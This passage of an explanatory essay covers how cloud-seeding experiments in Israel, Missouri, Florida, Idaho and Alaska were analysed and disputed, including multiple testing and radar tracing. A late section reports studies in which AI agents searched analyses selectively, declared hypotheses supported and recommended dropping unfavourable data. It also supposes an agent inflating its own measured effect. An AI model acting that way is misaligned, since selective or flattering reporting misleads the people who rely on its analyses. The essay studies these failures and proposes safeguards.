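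Israel 1 is harder to dismiss, because its 15% gain came from the full crossover. But a crossover can't cancel luck that affects only one area. Suppose seeding does nothing, but the days when planes seed the centre happen to bring 30% more rain to the centre and the usual amount to the north. The two ratios are then 1.3 and 1, and the square root of their product is 1.14, so the experiment would show a 14% gain that seeding didn't cause.

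Something like this may have happened. Rangno and Hobbs found apparent effects in the buffer zone between the targets, on the coast only a few kilometres downwind of the planes, and in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan. Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011) wrote in *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati* that most of Israel 1's gain came from the centre, and that a 1973 analysis had found even stronger effects beyond it, east of the Jordan.

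The probability that luck explains Israel 1's result depends on more than the significance level, which was under 1%. The National Academies' *Glaciogenic and Hygroscopic Seeding* accepts the counterargument that the probability of a false positive is simply the significance level, but that is only the chance of a false positive if seeding does nothing. The heavier rain in Jordan makes luck a more likely explanation. Israel 1 also became famous as an exception among many disappointing trials, and in 50 trials of a useless treatment, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.009 or lower is more than one in three.

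It may be impossible to reanalyze Israel 1. Consultants who tried to re-examine it for the water authorities in the 2000s learned that the source data were on computer tapes that were “difficult, if not impossible” to reproduce.

### Storms that favoured the hills

Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, suggested why the comparison with the coast might have failed. In Israel 2, deep low-pressure systems occurred on 41% of the days when planes seeded the north and 28% of the days when they did not. Winds about 1.5 km up were also a fifth stronger on the seeded days. Strong winds carry rain clouds inland and lift them over the hills, so rain increases more there than on the coast. The double ratio can't correct for this, because it only works if natural conditions change the rain in both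 places by the same proportion.

Levin and colleagues then made the same comparison in central Israel, about 100 km to the south. The table shows average rain on days when planes seeded the north, divided by average rain on the other days.

| | Inland | Coast | Inland ÷ coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Centre | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The centre had the same relative increase inland, although no plane was seeding it on those days. This evidence is not fully independent, because planes seeded the centre on the other days. The ratio of 1.15 is therefore largely the inverse of the known southern loss (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87).

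Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati (2011) similarly argued in *Comment on “Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel”* that the crossover analysis had already shown this in 1990. They added that, by Rosenfeld and Farbstein's calculation, the difference in storms explained less than half of the northern gain, and objected that Levin and colleagues had ignored Israel 1.

A rough calculation supports their argument about the storms. Deep lows brought 50% of the rain on seeded days and 37% on unseeded days. Even if deep lows increased the ratio of inland to coastal rain by half, the difference between those shares would produce a false gain of only about 5%.

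Levin and colleagues answered that nobody can divide the gain so precisely. In a study of 420 rain events, 20 weather variables together explained only about 43% of the variation in the ratio between coastal and hill rain. The rest could easily include luck that doesn't show up in a count of deep lows. Even on unseeded days, the ratio of rain in the eastern Upper Galilee to rain on the coast varied between periods. Among periods with about as much coastal rain as the unseeded days of Israel 2, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.33, a difference of 16%, though slow drift may account for part of it.

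They also argued that if storms explained only part of the northern gain, they could explain only part of the southern loss. Seeding would then have reduced rain in the south by about 9%, but Israel 3 showed no effect there. This argument is weaker because it works only if Israel 3 was precise enough to detect a 9% loss.

### Could desert dust explain the opposite results?

Rosenfeld argued that desert dust already seeds many clouds, especially in the south, so silver iodide adds little. Rosenfeld and Farbstein divided Israel 2's northern data into days with and without dust haze, and found a 26% gain on the 202 days without dust and no effect on the 182 days with it. In the south, the effect in Israel 2 and Israel 3 was also more positive on days without dust, by 16%.

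This pattern is some of the best evidence for a real effect, because it appears in both areas and has a plausible mechanism. But it came from reanalysis, and the explanation soon needed another condition. In *Seeding effectiveness*, Rosenfeld and Nirel (1996) found that on dusty days in the north, the apparent effect was +11% when the southern edge of the rain system lay in the south and −11% when it lay in the north. They suggested that rain falling farther south washes dust out of the air before it reaches the north. That may be true, but like any exploratory finding, it would need to be confirmed by a new experiment.

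Measurements inside the clouds also gave mixed evidence on whether seeding could help. Levin and others reported in 1996 that Israeli clouds often had more than 100 ice crystals per litre at temperatures as high as −10 °C, over ten times the earlier figure. That much natural ice would reduce the need for silver iodide. Later researchers made 27 flights over the target area and often found clouds with a lot of supercooled water that seeding could use. They also found that sea salt and ice falling from higher clouds seeded some clouds naturally.

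### The operational years

After 1975 nobody assigned seeding at random in the north, but evaluators could still learn something from accidental gaps, such as days when a technical fault stopped the seeding. These gaps are a reasonable substitute for random assignment as long as their causes have nothing to do with the weather. Benjamini and colleagues report that estimates of seeding's effect during the operational years fell from 6–11% through 1990 to zero by 2002.

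They attribute both estimates to such gaps, but the methods differed. The earlier estimate comes from *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel* (Nirel and Rosenfeld, 1995), which used a historical regression of target rain on control rain. The later one comes from a 2006 report by Kessler and others, in which the double ratio showed no gain but the regression showed some. Rosenfeld objected that most of the report's unseeded days from the operational period were late in the rainy season, when the hills naturally get a larger share of the rain. If so, even the comparison based on accidental gaps was biased and could hide a real gain.

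*On the State of Cloud Seeding for Rain Enhancement* reports that, in the same analysis, seeding appeared to increase rain by about 30% in storms that brought less than 5 mm a day, but to have no effect or even reduce rain by 10% in storms that brought more than 15 mm. The gain and the 10% loss would cancel out if heavy storms supplied three times as much rain as light ones.

*Separation between cloud-seeding and air-pollution effects* (Givati and Rosenfeld, 2005) argued that seeding still worked but that air pollution hid the gain by suppressing rain over the hills. Givati and Rosenfeld found that the ratio of hill rain to coastal rain fell by 15% between 1950 and 2002. The ratio was 12–14% higher on seeded days than on unseeded days, but followed the same downward trend on both. If they were right, comparing recent seeded days with unseeded days from the 1950s would make effective seeding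 look useless.

This is a serious objection to one of Levin and colleagues' main results, a double ratio of exactly 1.00 for 1949 to 2007, because many of their unseeded days came from before 1975. It also conflicts with Nirel and Rosenfeld's defence of their method, which depended on a stable relationship between target and control. However, a falling ratio would mean that Nirel and Rosenfeld's 6–11% estimate was too low.

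In a *Reply* to Givati and Rosenfeld, the critics Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2009) found no decline in the ratio on the western slopes, where the pollution theory predicts one. The ratio fell only on the eastern slopes of the Galilee mountains. Halfon, Levin and Alpert (2009) point out that planes had been seeding clouds for years to bring rain to those eastern slopes.

Levin and colleagues also replied that pollution increases gradually, but the ratio of target to coastal rain on seeded days had dropped below its pre-seeding level by 1975–78, the first three years of regular operations. We would expect a sudden drop if the high ratio in Israel 2 was due to chance.

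Israel could have avoided much of this argument by leaving a random fifth of suitable days unseeded. At Israel 4's rate of 29 units a year, 38 winters would have produced about 1,100 units, just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain with a control variate as good as Israel 4's forecast. Pollution would have affected the seeded and unseeded days alike. For the same reason, the owner of an invoice agent should keep leaving some customers out at random after the first trial. If payments get worse, the owner can check whether the agent has stopped helping or customers are short of money.

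### Did the effect fade, or was it never there?

The explanations make different predictions about what happened after the early experiments.

| Explanation | Early gains | After 1975 | Effect expected in Israel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding never worked | Luck | The gain disappears at once | None |
| The effect faded | Real | The gain shrinks gradually | Little or none |
| Pollution hides the effect | Real | Seeding still adds 12–14%, but pollution removes about as much | 12–14% |

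Israel 4 could not have shown whether the effect had faded or never existed, even with a perfectly precise result of zero, because both explanations predict no effect by 2013. It could in principle have tested the pollution explanation, but its 95% interval runs from an 11% decrease to a 16% increase. That range includes the 12–14% increase the pollution explanation predicts and the 13% and 15% increases reported from the early experiments.

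The result is still some evidence against a large effect today. Given Israel 4's standard error, an estimate of 1.8% is about three times as likely if seeding does nothing as if it adds 13%. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of the 13% effect at about one in four.

The earlier evidence is more informative about the 1960s and 1970s. Luck explains the missing gain in Israel 2's crossover, the heavy rain in neighbouring countries and the sudden drop after 1975 better than a gradual decline does. So the large early gains were probably not real, though seeding may have added a few per cent all along, too little to detect.

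Givati and Rosenfeld, two of the main defenders of seeding, co-wrote the Israel 4 paper, which adds that seeding might still work in Israel under certain conditions.

### Why the Water Authority could stop anyway

The Water Authority only had to decide whether seeding was worth paying for. Earlier figures had made it look very attractive. Israel National News' *Seeding the clouds* reported a 13% increase in rain, which added about 60 million cubic metres of water a year. It put the cost at 0.1 shekels per cubic metre, or 5% of the cost of desalination, which implies about 2 shekels for desalinated water.

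If the extra water is proportional to the extra rain, a 1.8% increase in rain would supply about 8 million cubic metres. Israel National News' *Cloud seeding* reports that stopping would save over 3 million shekels a year, so the water would cost roughly 0.4 shekels per cubic metre. If the gain were real, even 1.8% would be a bargain in a drought by these rough figures.

But there was no drought when the authority and the national water company announced the halt in early 2021. After several wet winters, Lake Kinneret was only 85 centimetres below its maximum level, according to Globes' *Cloud seeding halted as Kinneret rises*. The authority expected not to need seeding that year or in the next three. It was also prepared to open a dam and release water from the lake if necessary, in which case extra rain would flow out of the lake without replacing any desalinated water.

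Desalination also gave Israel a more dependable supply for dry years. The country began introducing seawater plants in 2006, and the State Comptroller of Israel (2024) puts their 2022 capacity at about 596 million cubic metres, roughly 70 times what a 1.8% gain from seeding would provide. The plants work without clouds. Operators can also measure their output directly, whereas nobody could tell whether seeding supplied 8 million cubic metres, many times that amount or none.

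The authority can also start seeding again if conditions change. The State Comptroller expects Israel's natural water supply to fall from 1,278 million cubic metres in 2022 to 886 million in 2050, while demand for fresh water rises by half. Extra rain would then be worth more, but another trial like Israel 4 would still be too short to detect a gain of a few per cent.

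## How much can the choice of analysis change the answer?

The arguments over Climax and Israel 2 were largely about which days, stations and categories to compare. Analysts can get different answers from the same data without making an obvious mistake. If they choose a method after seeing the results, they can easily end up with the answer they expected. AI agents now make it much faster and cheaper to try many methods and choose among the results.

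### Whitetop: 198 days, several answers

The meteorologist Roscoe Braham set up Project Whitetop in Missouri to test whether cloud seeding changed the likelihood or amount of rain, and to avoid the statistical errors of early seeding work. His advisers included the statistician Brownlee, who had attacked how commercial projects were evaluated. By Braham's account, the team used morning weather measurements to pick promising summer days between 1960 and 1964, then randomly assigned 102 of them to be seeded and 96 to be left unseeded. On seeded days, three light planes released silver iodide for six hours along a 30-mile line. A radar and 49 rain gauges took measurements within 60 miles.

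Overall, less rain fell on seeded days, but the statistical evidence for a real decrease was very weak. The team then sorted the days by the height of the tallest clouds. When these reached between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, seeding seemed to increase rain by 68% to 100%. On the 85 days with taller clouds, it seemed to reduce rain strongly. The team also sorted the days by wind speed, wind direction and hours of seeding. Braham accepted that the team had made these divisions after the fact, but argued that they were physically consistent, since the tallest clouds often had plenty of natural ice already.

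Sorting by cloud height is also a problem because seeding may change the height. The tallest clouds were about 3,000 feet higher on seeded days, although a cloud model had predicted they would naturally be 3,000 feet lower. If seeding pushed some medium clouds above 40,000 feet, those days would move into the tall group and probably lower its average rainfall, even if no cloud lost any rain.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman and colleagues at Berkeley reanalysed the same days and found a different pattern. Dawkins and Scott, two members of the group, report that rain was 19% lower on seeded days across an area of 100,000 square miles, far larger than the target, though the difference was not quite significant. They also report that when the group sorted the days by wind, there was no significant change on days that met Braham's wind criterion, but 43% to 63% less rain with seeding on the other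 days. Braham accused the group of searching for the days with the worst results, which the group denied.

Neyman also objected that the team had not followed its own rules for choosing days. It had included several days that fell just short of the criteria and had sometimes relied on the judgement of the meteorologist in charge. Neyman's group suspected a problem with the randomization and urged extreme caution about any conclusion from Whitetop. Braham replied that the team had excluded ten days because the planes could not operate, including two when storms had flooded the runway. If the team excluded such days only when they had been drawn for seeding, the seeded group would lose some of its wettest days, and seeding would appear to reduce rainfall.

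The simplest explanation for losses that extended so far, including upwind of the planes, is that the seeded days were naturally drier. Neyman thought seeding could affect rain hundreds of kilometres away, but he left Whitetop out of the evidence for this because of doubts about its randomization.

If Neyman was right about distant effects, using a control area could be misleading. Neyman (1979), in *Comments on the Special Issue of Communications in Statistics*, gives an example from Tasmania, where the target had 8% less rain in seeded periods than in unseeded ones. One control area had 21% less and another had 8% less. With the first control area, the double ratio is 0.92/0.79, or 1.16, an apparent gain of 16%. With the second, it is 1, which means no apparent effect. If seeding had reduced rain everywhere, as Neyman suspected, the target's true loss would be 8%. We can't tell from the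 rainfall figures alone which of the three answers is correct.

### Florida: exploration followed by a test

Whitetop had no second phase to test the patterns its analysts found. Braham thought a repeat was necessary but hesitated to recommend one, because the seeding might have reduced rain in a place that needed it.

The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment (FACE) had two phases. Crews dropped silver iodide flares into the tops of summer clouds from planes, hoping that the heat released by freezing would make the clouds grow. On randomly chosen control days, they made identical flights with dummy flares. The exploratory phase, FACE-1, ran from 1970 to 1976 and suggested that seeding increased rain.

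FACE-1 left a lot to the experimenters' judgement. They could end a day after 60 flares, instead of the usual 200 to 300, if the clouds no longer looked suitable. One measure of rainfall covered only a “floating target”, the groups of clouds that they considered suitable for seeding. The dummy flares were supposed to keep the crews from knowing on which days they were really seeding, but the crews could often guess from how the clouds behaved. Most of the evidence for a gain in rainfall came from a few very large storms.

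The confirmatory phase, FACE-2, ran from 1978 to 1980 and did not confirm the increase, though three summers were too few to rule out a modest gain. Attempts to add ice to convective clouds, the heaped clouds that bring summer showers, typically ended this way. According to *A Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement* (Silverman, 2003), later experiments had never confirmed any of the gains found in exploratory work.

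### Multiple testing

If there is no effect, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one.

The Whitetop team divided days by cloud height, hours of seeding, wind speed and wind direction, which produced ten groups. They measured both rain and radar echoes, during and after seeding, which allows 40 comparisons. If seeding did nothing, about two would be significant at the 0.05 level on average. These tests overlap, so the 64% calculation doesn't apply directly, but overlap doesn't change the average number of false positives. A similar search produced the warm-storm category at Climax.

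The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall threshold of 5%, each test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests overlap.

Dividing the allowable error among several tests lowers an experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Israel 4 tested a single main hypothesis and had about an 83% chance of detecting a 20% increase in rain. At a significance threshold of 0.0025, the chance would have been about 42%. Fowler, Brown and Gilleland argue in *The Magnifying Glass Versus the Rubber Stamp* that dividing the error leaves seeding experiments almost unable to detect anything. They recommend exploring freely in one phase and then testing one question in another.

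### The correction applied to salt seeding

Silverman applied the Bonferroni correction to trials of hygroscopic seeding, which uses salt particles that attract water and help droplets grow. Researchers in South Africa had randomly seeded 62 of 127 storms. Silverman concluded from the design documents that the main analysis should compare rain in five ten-minute windows, so each comparison needed a p-value of 0.01 or lower. Researchers in Mexico later repeated the experiment with 99 storms.

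| Minutes after the decision | South Africa: gain | p | Mexico: gain | p | Mexico: p after adjusting for earlier rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 21% | 0.192 | 42% | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| 20–30 | 38% | 0.096 | 56% | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| 30–40 | 62% | 0.038 | 91% | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| 40–50 | 116% | 0.006 | 72% | 0.088 | 0.032 |
| 50–60 | 133% | 0.014 | 86% | 0.098 | 0.046 |

Three of the South African windows have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only one is below the corrected threshold. Its p-value of 0.006 is low enough if the analyst corrects for eight tests, but not for nine. The original team had examined several parts of the rainfall distribution in each window, which could raise the count.

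The Mexican team's design listed so many hypotheses that none was likely to pass. Silverman counted the experiment as a failure to replicate, but added that it would have succeeded if its design had specified the same hypotheses as South Africa's. That is true only of the adjusted results in the last column. No Mexican window reaches 0.01 by the unadjusted measure that Silverman treated as the South African plan. The adjustment is sensible, because the seeded storms already had more rain before the decision, but the replication succeeds only with it.

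A trial in Thailand tested two hypotheses, so each needed a p-value of 0.025 or less to be significant. Rain in the first half hour after treatment did not increase significantly (p = 0.44), but rain over the whole life of the clouds more than doubled (p = 0.02). Silverman found these results impressive but still considered hygroscopic seeding unproven, partly because the gains came later than the theory predicted. In Thailand, the gains appeared mainly in unseeded clouds.

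### AI agents with opposite beliefs

Trying another way of sorting the data took an analyst in the 1970s days or weeks, but an AI agent can do it in minutes. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether assigning a belief to an agent would change its conclusions.

They used four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing views and assigned each description to 20 agents. All the agents had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously, but none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the earlier results before it continued, and then chose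 one of the 100 results as its main finding.

The two groups reached different conclusions on all four questions, and often opposite ones. On the immigration question, agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that it reduced support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

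The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and then diverged. When a simple model showed a small negative effect, one anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either reaction is defensible, but each agent questioned only results it didn't expect. Choosing a single final model widened the gap further.

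Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any true association with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank by more than half but did not disappear, so the agents could produce opposing conclusions even when the data contained no true association.

A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%) as free of major errors. Human experts rated a sample of 40 reports, 31 of which got a pass from most of their raters. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, not the other 99 models, so they couldn't notice a selective search. The experts also often disagreed with one another, so a pass is rather weak evidence of quality.

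### What the m-value measures

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value as a check on this kind of selection. A p-value asks how often chance would produce such an extreme result if the data varied and the analysis stayed the same. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If *t* is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

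The shares come from a large collection of analyses that agents carried out and reviewers accepted. If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. A low m means that few acceptable analyses would have given such an extreme answer.

In the Idaho snow reanalysis, only eight of the 306 well-fitting groups of control stations gave an increase of about 12% or more, so the m-value is 2 × 8/306, or about 0.05.

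For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. Of the results human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same collection. This is consistent with selective reporting, but the teams may also have preferred different methods from the agents. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model the agents never tried.

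The m-value can't reveal an error that affects every analysis. All 306 Idaho groups used snow measured on 1 April, after melting had distorted the comparison, so a typical result from that collection would have had a high m-value and still been too large. The m-value also can't reveal a lucky draw, storms assigned to the wrong days, or an operator's unrecorded hunches. A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because the best analysis may be one that few agents choose. The m-value also depends on the agents and instructions used to produce the collection, although a different model gave similar rankings in this case.

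### Steady estimates, changed verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) got a seemingly contradictory result on the same immigration question. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each under several instructions. Telling the agents that they held an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates or conclusions.

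An explicit instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect, but only on one agent's conclusions. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code rarely loosened a standard it had stated. But in 12 runs its plan included no standard for support, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significant, and it declared support in at least ten of them.

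The two studies differ partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, while Miao and colleagues compared the single result each agent chose to report. Suppose two agents fit the same 100 models, with effects spread evenly from −0.02 to +0.02. Their averages are identical, but if one agent reports the lowest result and the other the highest, their reported results differ by 0.04.

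Selection can't explain everything, because the averages for each round also diverged between Miao and colleagues' agents. Miao and colleagues told the agents to recall their perspective before every round, while Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. The studies used different models too, so it isn't clear how much each of these differences mattered. Together, the studies suggest that an evaluator should check both the full set of estimates and the rule used to draw a conclusion from them.

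### Fixing the analysis in advance

The same problem has appeared in routine work at Meta. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff analyse A/B tests, which are randomized trials of different versions of a product. The agent chooses which analyses to run and ordinary software calculates every number, which prevents arithmetic errors but not selective analysis. In several sessions, the agent recommended ways to make a result look better, such as removing days with unfavourable readings.

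Each extra comparison takes seconds, and someone who checks five unrelated measures in each of four weeks has made 20 tests. Meta now audits sessions for this kind of searching. Daley and colleagues say that decisions to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test begins. Staff can still explore the data freely when they are looking for a fault.

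Preregistration means publicly fixing these choices before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments on how agents behave. Researchers would record the exact model version, instructions, settings, main outcome and rules for excluding data, as well as how many versions they tried in pilot tests. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. The results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite one.

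Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because expense no longer limits the search. A more serious objection than low cost is that researchers could find a version that works and only then register it. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose their pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher could lie. This is harder in a real-world trial, because nobody can analyse next month's payments before customers make them. A dated plan is therefore much stronger evidence in a trial of the invoice agent than in a simulation that takes a minute to run.

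### When the agent analyses its own effect

An agent that evaluates its own work has more choices to exploit than an outside analyst. It may decide which invoices count as handled, how to record a failed reminder, when the trial ends and which statistical model to fit. It also knows which customers it reminded. Whitetop's supervisors would likewise know the seeding dates, so its planners wanted an independent group to analyse the rain gauge data.

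Suppose an agent is randomly assigned half of 6,500 invoices and has no effect on them. If it divides all the invoices into 20 equal groups by type of customer and reports the best group, that group will show a gain of about 10 percentage points on average, more than three times the real gain of 3 points that a trial of this size could reliably detect. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply because it finds the best group more convincing than the others. It may even give a sensible explanation for why reminders work on those customers. If its pay or training depends on the reported gain, it has a further reason to prefer that group.

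The owner can prevent most of this by fixing the main outcome, the exclusions, the end date and the analysis code before the first random assignment. A separate system should hold the assignments and read the payments directly from the bank records. Neyman similarly recommended that a separate centre issue the random assignments in cloud seeding experiments.

The agent can still search the results for customers who respond especially well, as long as the owner tests any promising group in a new trial. Its work may be easier to audit than a human analyst's, because software can log every model the agent fits. But the log has to be outside the agent's control, and somebody has to count the analyses it tried and did not report.

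## Can physical traces of an intervention stand in for statistics?

Seeding trials need many cases because they compare total snowfall, most of which has nothing to do with seeding. Physical tracing avoids this problem by following the silver iodide released from a plane. If the theory is right, ice should appear when and where the wind would have carried the silver iodide, then grow and fall. Radar aimed at that strip of cloud can detect an amount of snow too small to notice in a winter's total. Researchers match contrails in satellite images to individual flights in much the same way.

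Geerts and Rauber favour tracing the physical effects of seeding, partly because it also shows which clouds respond. But an operator who credits seeding with a snowier winter makes four claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The operator released the material | Flight and flare logs | A flare fails to light |
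| The material reached a suitable cloud | Measurements from aircraft, silver in rain or snow | The flares burn out above the cloud |
| It formed snow that fell | Radar lines, ice crystals, snow gauges | The snow was natural |
| The season's total rose | Randomized trials, well-tested weather models | Too few storms responded, or the snow would have fallen anyway |

### Zigzags over Idaho

The clearest traces come from SNOWIE, a research project in Idaho's Payette basin in early 2017. A plane flew back and forth across the wind, releasing silver iodide upwind of the mountains. The wind carried the silver iodide downwind as the plane flew, so repeated passes along one straight track should have left a zigzag in the cloud. French, Friedrich and colleagues (2018) report in *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* that radar showed this pattern.

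The details of the radar lines also matched how the plane released the flares. In one case the plane dropped a flare about every 3 km, and the lines farthest downwind appeared on radar as separate spots about 3 km apart. On some later passes the plane also burned flares fixed to its wings, and those lines were continuous. When it went back to dropped flares alone, the spots returned.

A plane can create ice just by flying through supercooled cloud. Geerts and Rauber note that propellers could have made some of the ice in the famous seeding photographs of the 1940s. The 3 km spacing between spots helps rule out the plane itself as the cause here, because a propeller would leave a continuous line.

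A second case included an accidental control. The seeding plane made six passes, but the last four were about 1 km above the cloud, and the flares burned out before reaching it. Only two lines appeared, both from the first two passes. A research aircraft then flew through the lines and found 1 to 5 large ice crystals per litre of air, compared with fewer than 0.1 outside. On the research aircraft's early passes, the ice was within 1 or 2 km of where a steady wind would have carried the silver iodide.

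This is very strong evidence for the first three claims in these particular clouds, but French and colleagues state that it does not address how effective seeding is.

Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, estimated how much water fell in three cases. They removed natural echoes from the radar images by hand, then converted the strength of the remaining echoes into snowfall, using snow gauges to calibrate the conversion. They reported the results in acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres).

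| Day in January 2017 | Minutes of seeding | Estimated water (acre-feet) | 5th–95th percentile | Acre-feet per minute of seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 100 | 64–157 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 86 | 196 | 146–354 | 2.3 |
| 31 | 24 | 275 | 152–389 | 11.5 |

The measurements from 20 January come close to showing what would have happened without seeding. A gauge recorded no snow before the seeding lines arrived, 0.28 mm of water while they passed, and nothing afterward. Light natural snow was falling on 19 and 31 January, which makes the estimates for those days less certain. On 31 January, one gauge recorded an extra 0.25 mm as the lines passed, but a second gauge at the same site showed no noticeable increase. The amounts were tiny at any one place. The water from 19 January would be about 0.05 mm deep if spread over the area where it fell.

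Chemical tracing can provide evidence for a different step, that the seeding material reached the rain. Chemists have found silver from seeding in rainwater in northern Israel. But falling rain can wash particles out of the air below a cloud, so the silver may never have formed any ice. Even if it did, it might not have increased total precipitation. The Snowy Mountains trial, for example, passed only its silver test, not its test for increased precipitation.

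### Why three clear cases don't add up to a season

Geerts and Rauber count 18 cases of airborne seeding in SNOWIE, three of which had an unambiguous effect. *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall*, from UCAR, the consortium that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research, instead mentions 18 attempts in addition to the three. By either count, most attempts left no clear trace. Some may have failed, and natural snow may have hidden the effect of others.

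The clear cases are a poor basis for estimating how much an operator's seeding produces over a winter, because their rates differ so much. At the rates in the table, 50 hours of seeding would produce anywhere from 7,000 to 34,000 acre-feet, depending on which day was typical.

Probably none of the three cases was typical. They were clear because little natural snow was falling, and Geerts and Rauber call them “low-hanging fruit”. Seeding should also work best in clouds with plenty of supercooled water and little natural ice, so an average flight may well have produced less. But a wetter storm might have produced more, and we can't tell from these cases which effect is larger.

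The radar estimates also measure the snow in the seeding lines, not the net gain for the basin. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the seeded clouds might have produced snow anyway. If some of the same water would have fallen farther along in the basin without seeding, the net gain is smaller than the estimate. Calculating a percentage gain for the whole season requires including the storms that nobody seeded.

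The season's total precipitation couldn't show whether seeding had added snow either, because nearby unseeded areas also had unusually heavy snow. Tessendorf, French and colleagues (2019), in *A Transformational Approach to Winter Orographic Weather Modification Research*, report that precipitation was close to normal when SNOWIE began, but that the campaign period became the second wettest in 30 years. There was so much snow that the team stopped seeding on 7 March.

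Geerts and Rauber propose testing weather models against the clear cases, then using the models to simulate every seeded storm in a season with and without silver iodide, as in the Wyoming simulations. This is a better use of the clear cases than multiplying them. However, in one SNOWIE case, modellers had to adjust the upstream wind before their simulation reproduced the natural cloud.

### Rainmaker's seven signatures

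Rainmaker, an American company founded in 2023, seeds clouds from drones. Its *Validation Report* (2026) applies a method similar to SNOWIE's to about three hours of flights over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula on the night of 22 August 2026. Two drones released a total of about 374 grams of silver iodide over seven missions. Rainmaker's researchers identified a radar signature after each mission and estimated that the missions together produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of extra precipitation.

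The flare records support the claim that the drones released the material. The material plausibly reached suitable cloud, although the company's instruments detected supercooled water only intermittently. The evidence that it produced rain or snow is weaker than in Idaho, because natural precipitation surrounded the signatures.

Rainmaker's researchers used wind measurements to predict where each plume would go, looked there for a new radar echo and outlined it by hand. They also required the echo to move and grow as seeded ice should. All seven echoes appeared between 17 and 40 minutes after release. That consistency is some evidence that seeding caused them, but natural showers also drift with the wind, and the researchers knew when and where to look. A row of spots 3 km apart is much harder to mistake for natural precipitation than a single patch of stronger rain.

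Rainmaker could run a blind test by giving analysts radar images from nights without flights, along with invented release times, and counting how often they found a "signature".

The estimated amount of water depends heavily on how Rainmaker removed the background. Meteorologists measure the strength of a radar echo in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 means an echo ten times as strong. Rainmaker subtracted 5 dBZ from every point and then converted the echo strength *Z* to a precipitation rate *S* with

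Z = aSᵇ

where *b* is between 2 and 2.2. On the dBZ scale, subtracting 5 divides *Z* by about 3.2, which divides *S* by 1.7 to 1.8. If Rainmaker did the subtraction on that scale, as its description implies, it removed 41% to 44% of the estimated precipitation everywhere, regardless of how much was natural. The table shows what this would do to a signature of 20 dBZ when *b* is 2.

| Natural echo at the same place | Share actually due to seeding | Share credited to seeding |
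|---|---|---|
| 5 dBZ | 82% | 56% |
| 10 dBZ | 68% | 56% |
| 15 dBZ | 44% | 56% |
| 20 dBZ (seeding did nothing) | 0% | 56% |

The estimate could therefore be too low or too high. The last row is the most worrying, because an analyst who outlined a patch of purely natural rain would still credit more than half of it to seeding. It would be better to estimate the natural precipitation rate beside each signature and subtract that.

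The range of 45 to 65 acre-feet also runs only from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as Rainmaker states in a shorter announcement. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 42 to 89 acre-feet. Even this wider range covers only uncertainty in the choice of *a* and *b*, not errors in the hand-drawn outlines, in the background or in what happened to the precipitation below the lowest radar beam, roughly 2 km above sea level.

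The flights were also a small part of a longer campaign. National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) reports that Rainmaker flew in Alaska from early June to late August. We can't infer how often seeding worked over the summer from seven signatures from seven missions on one night.

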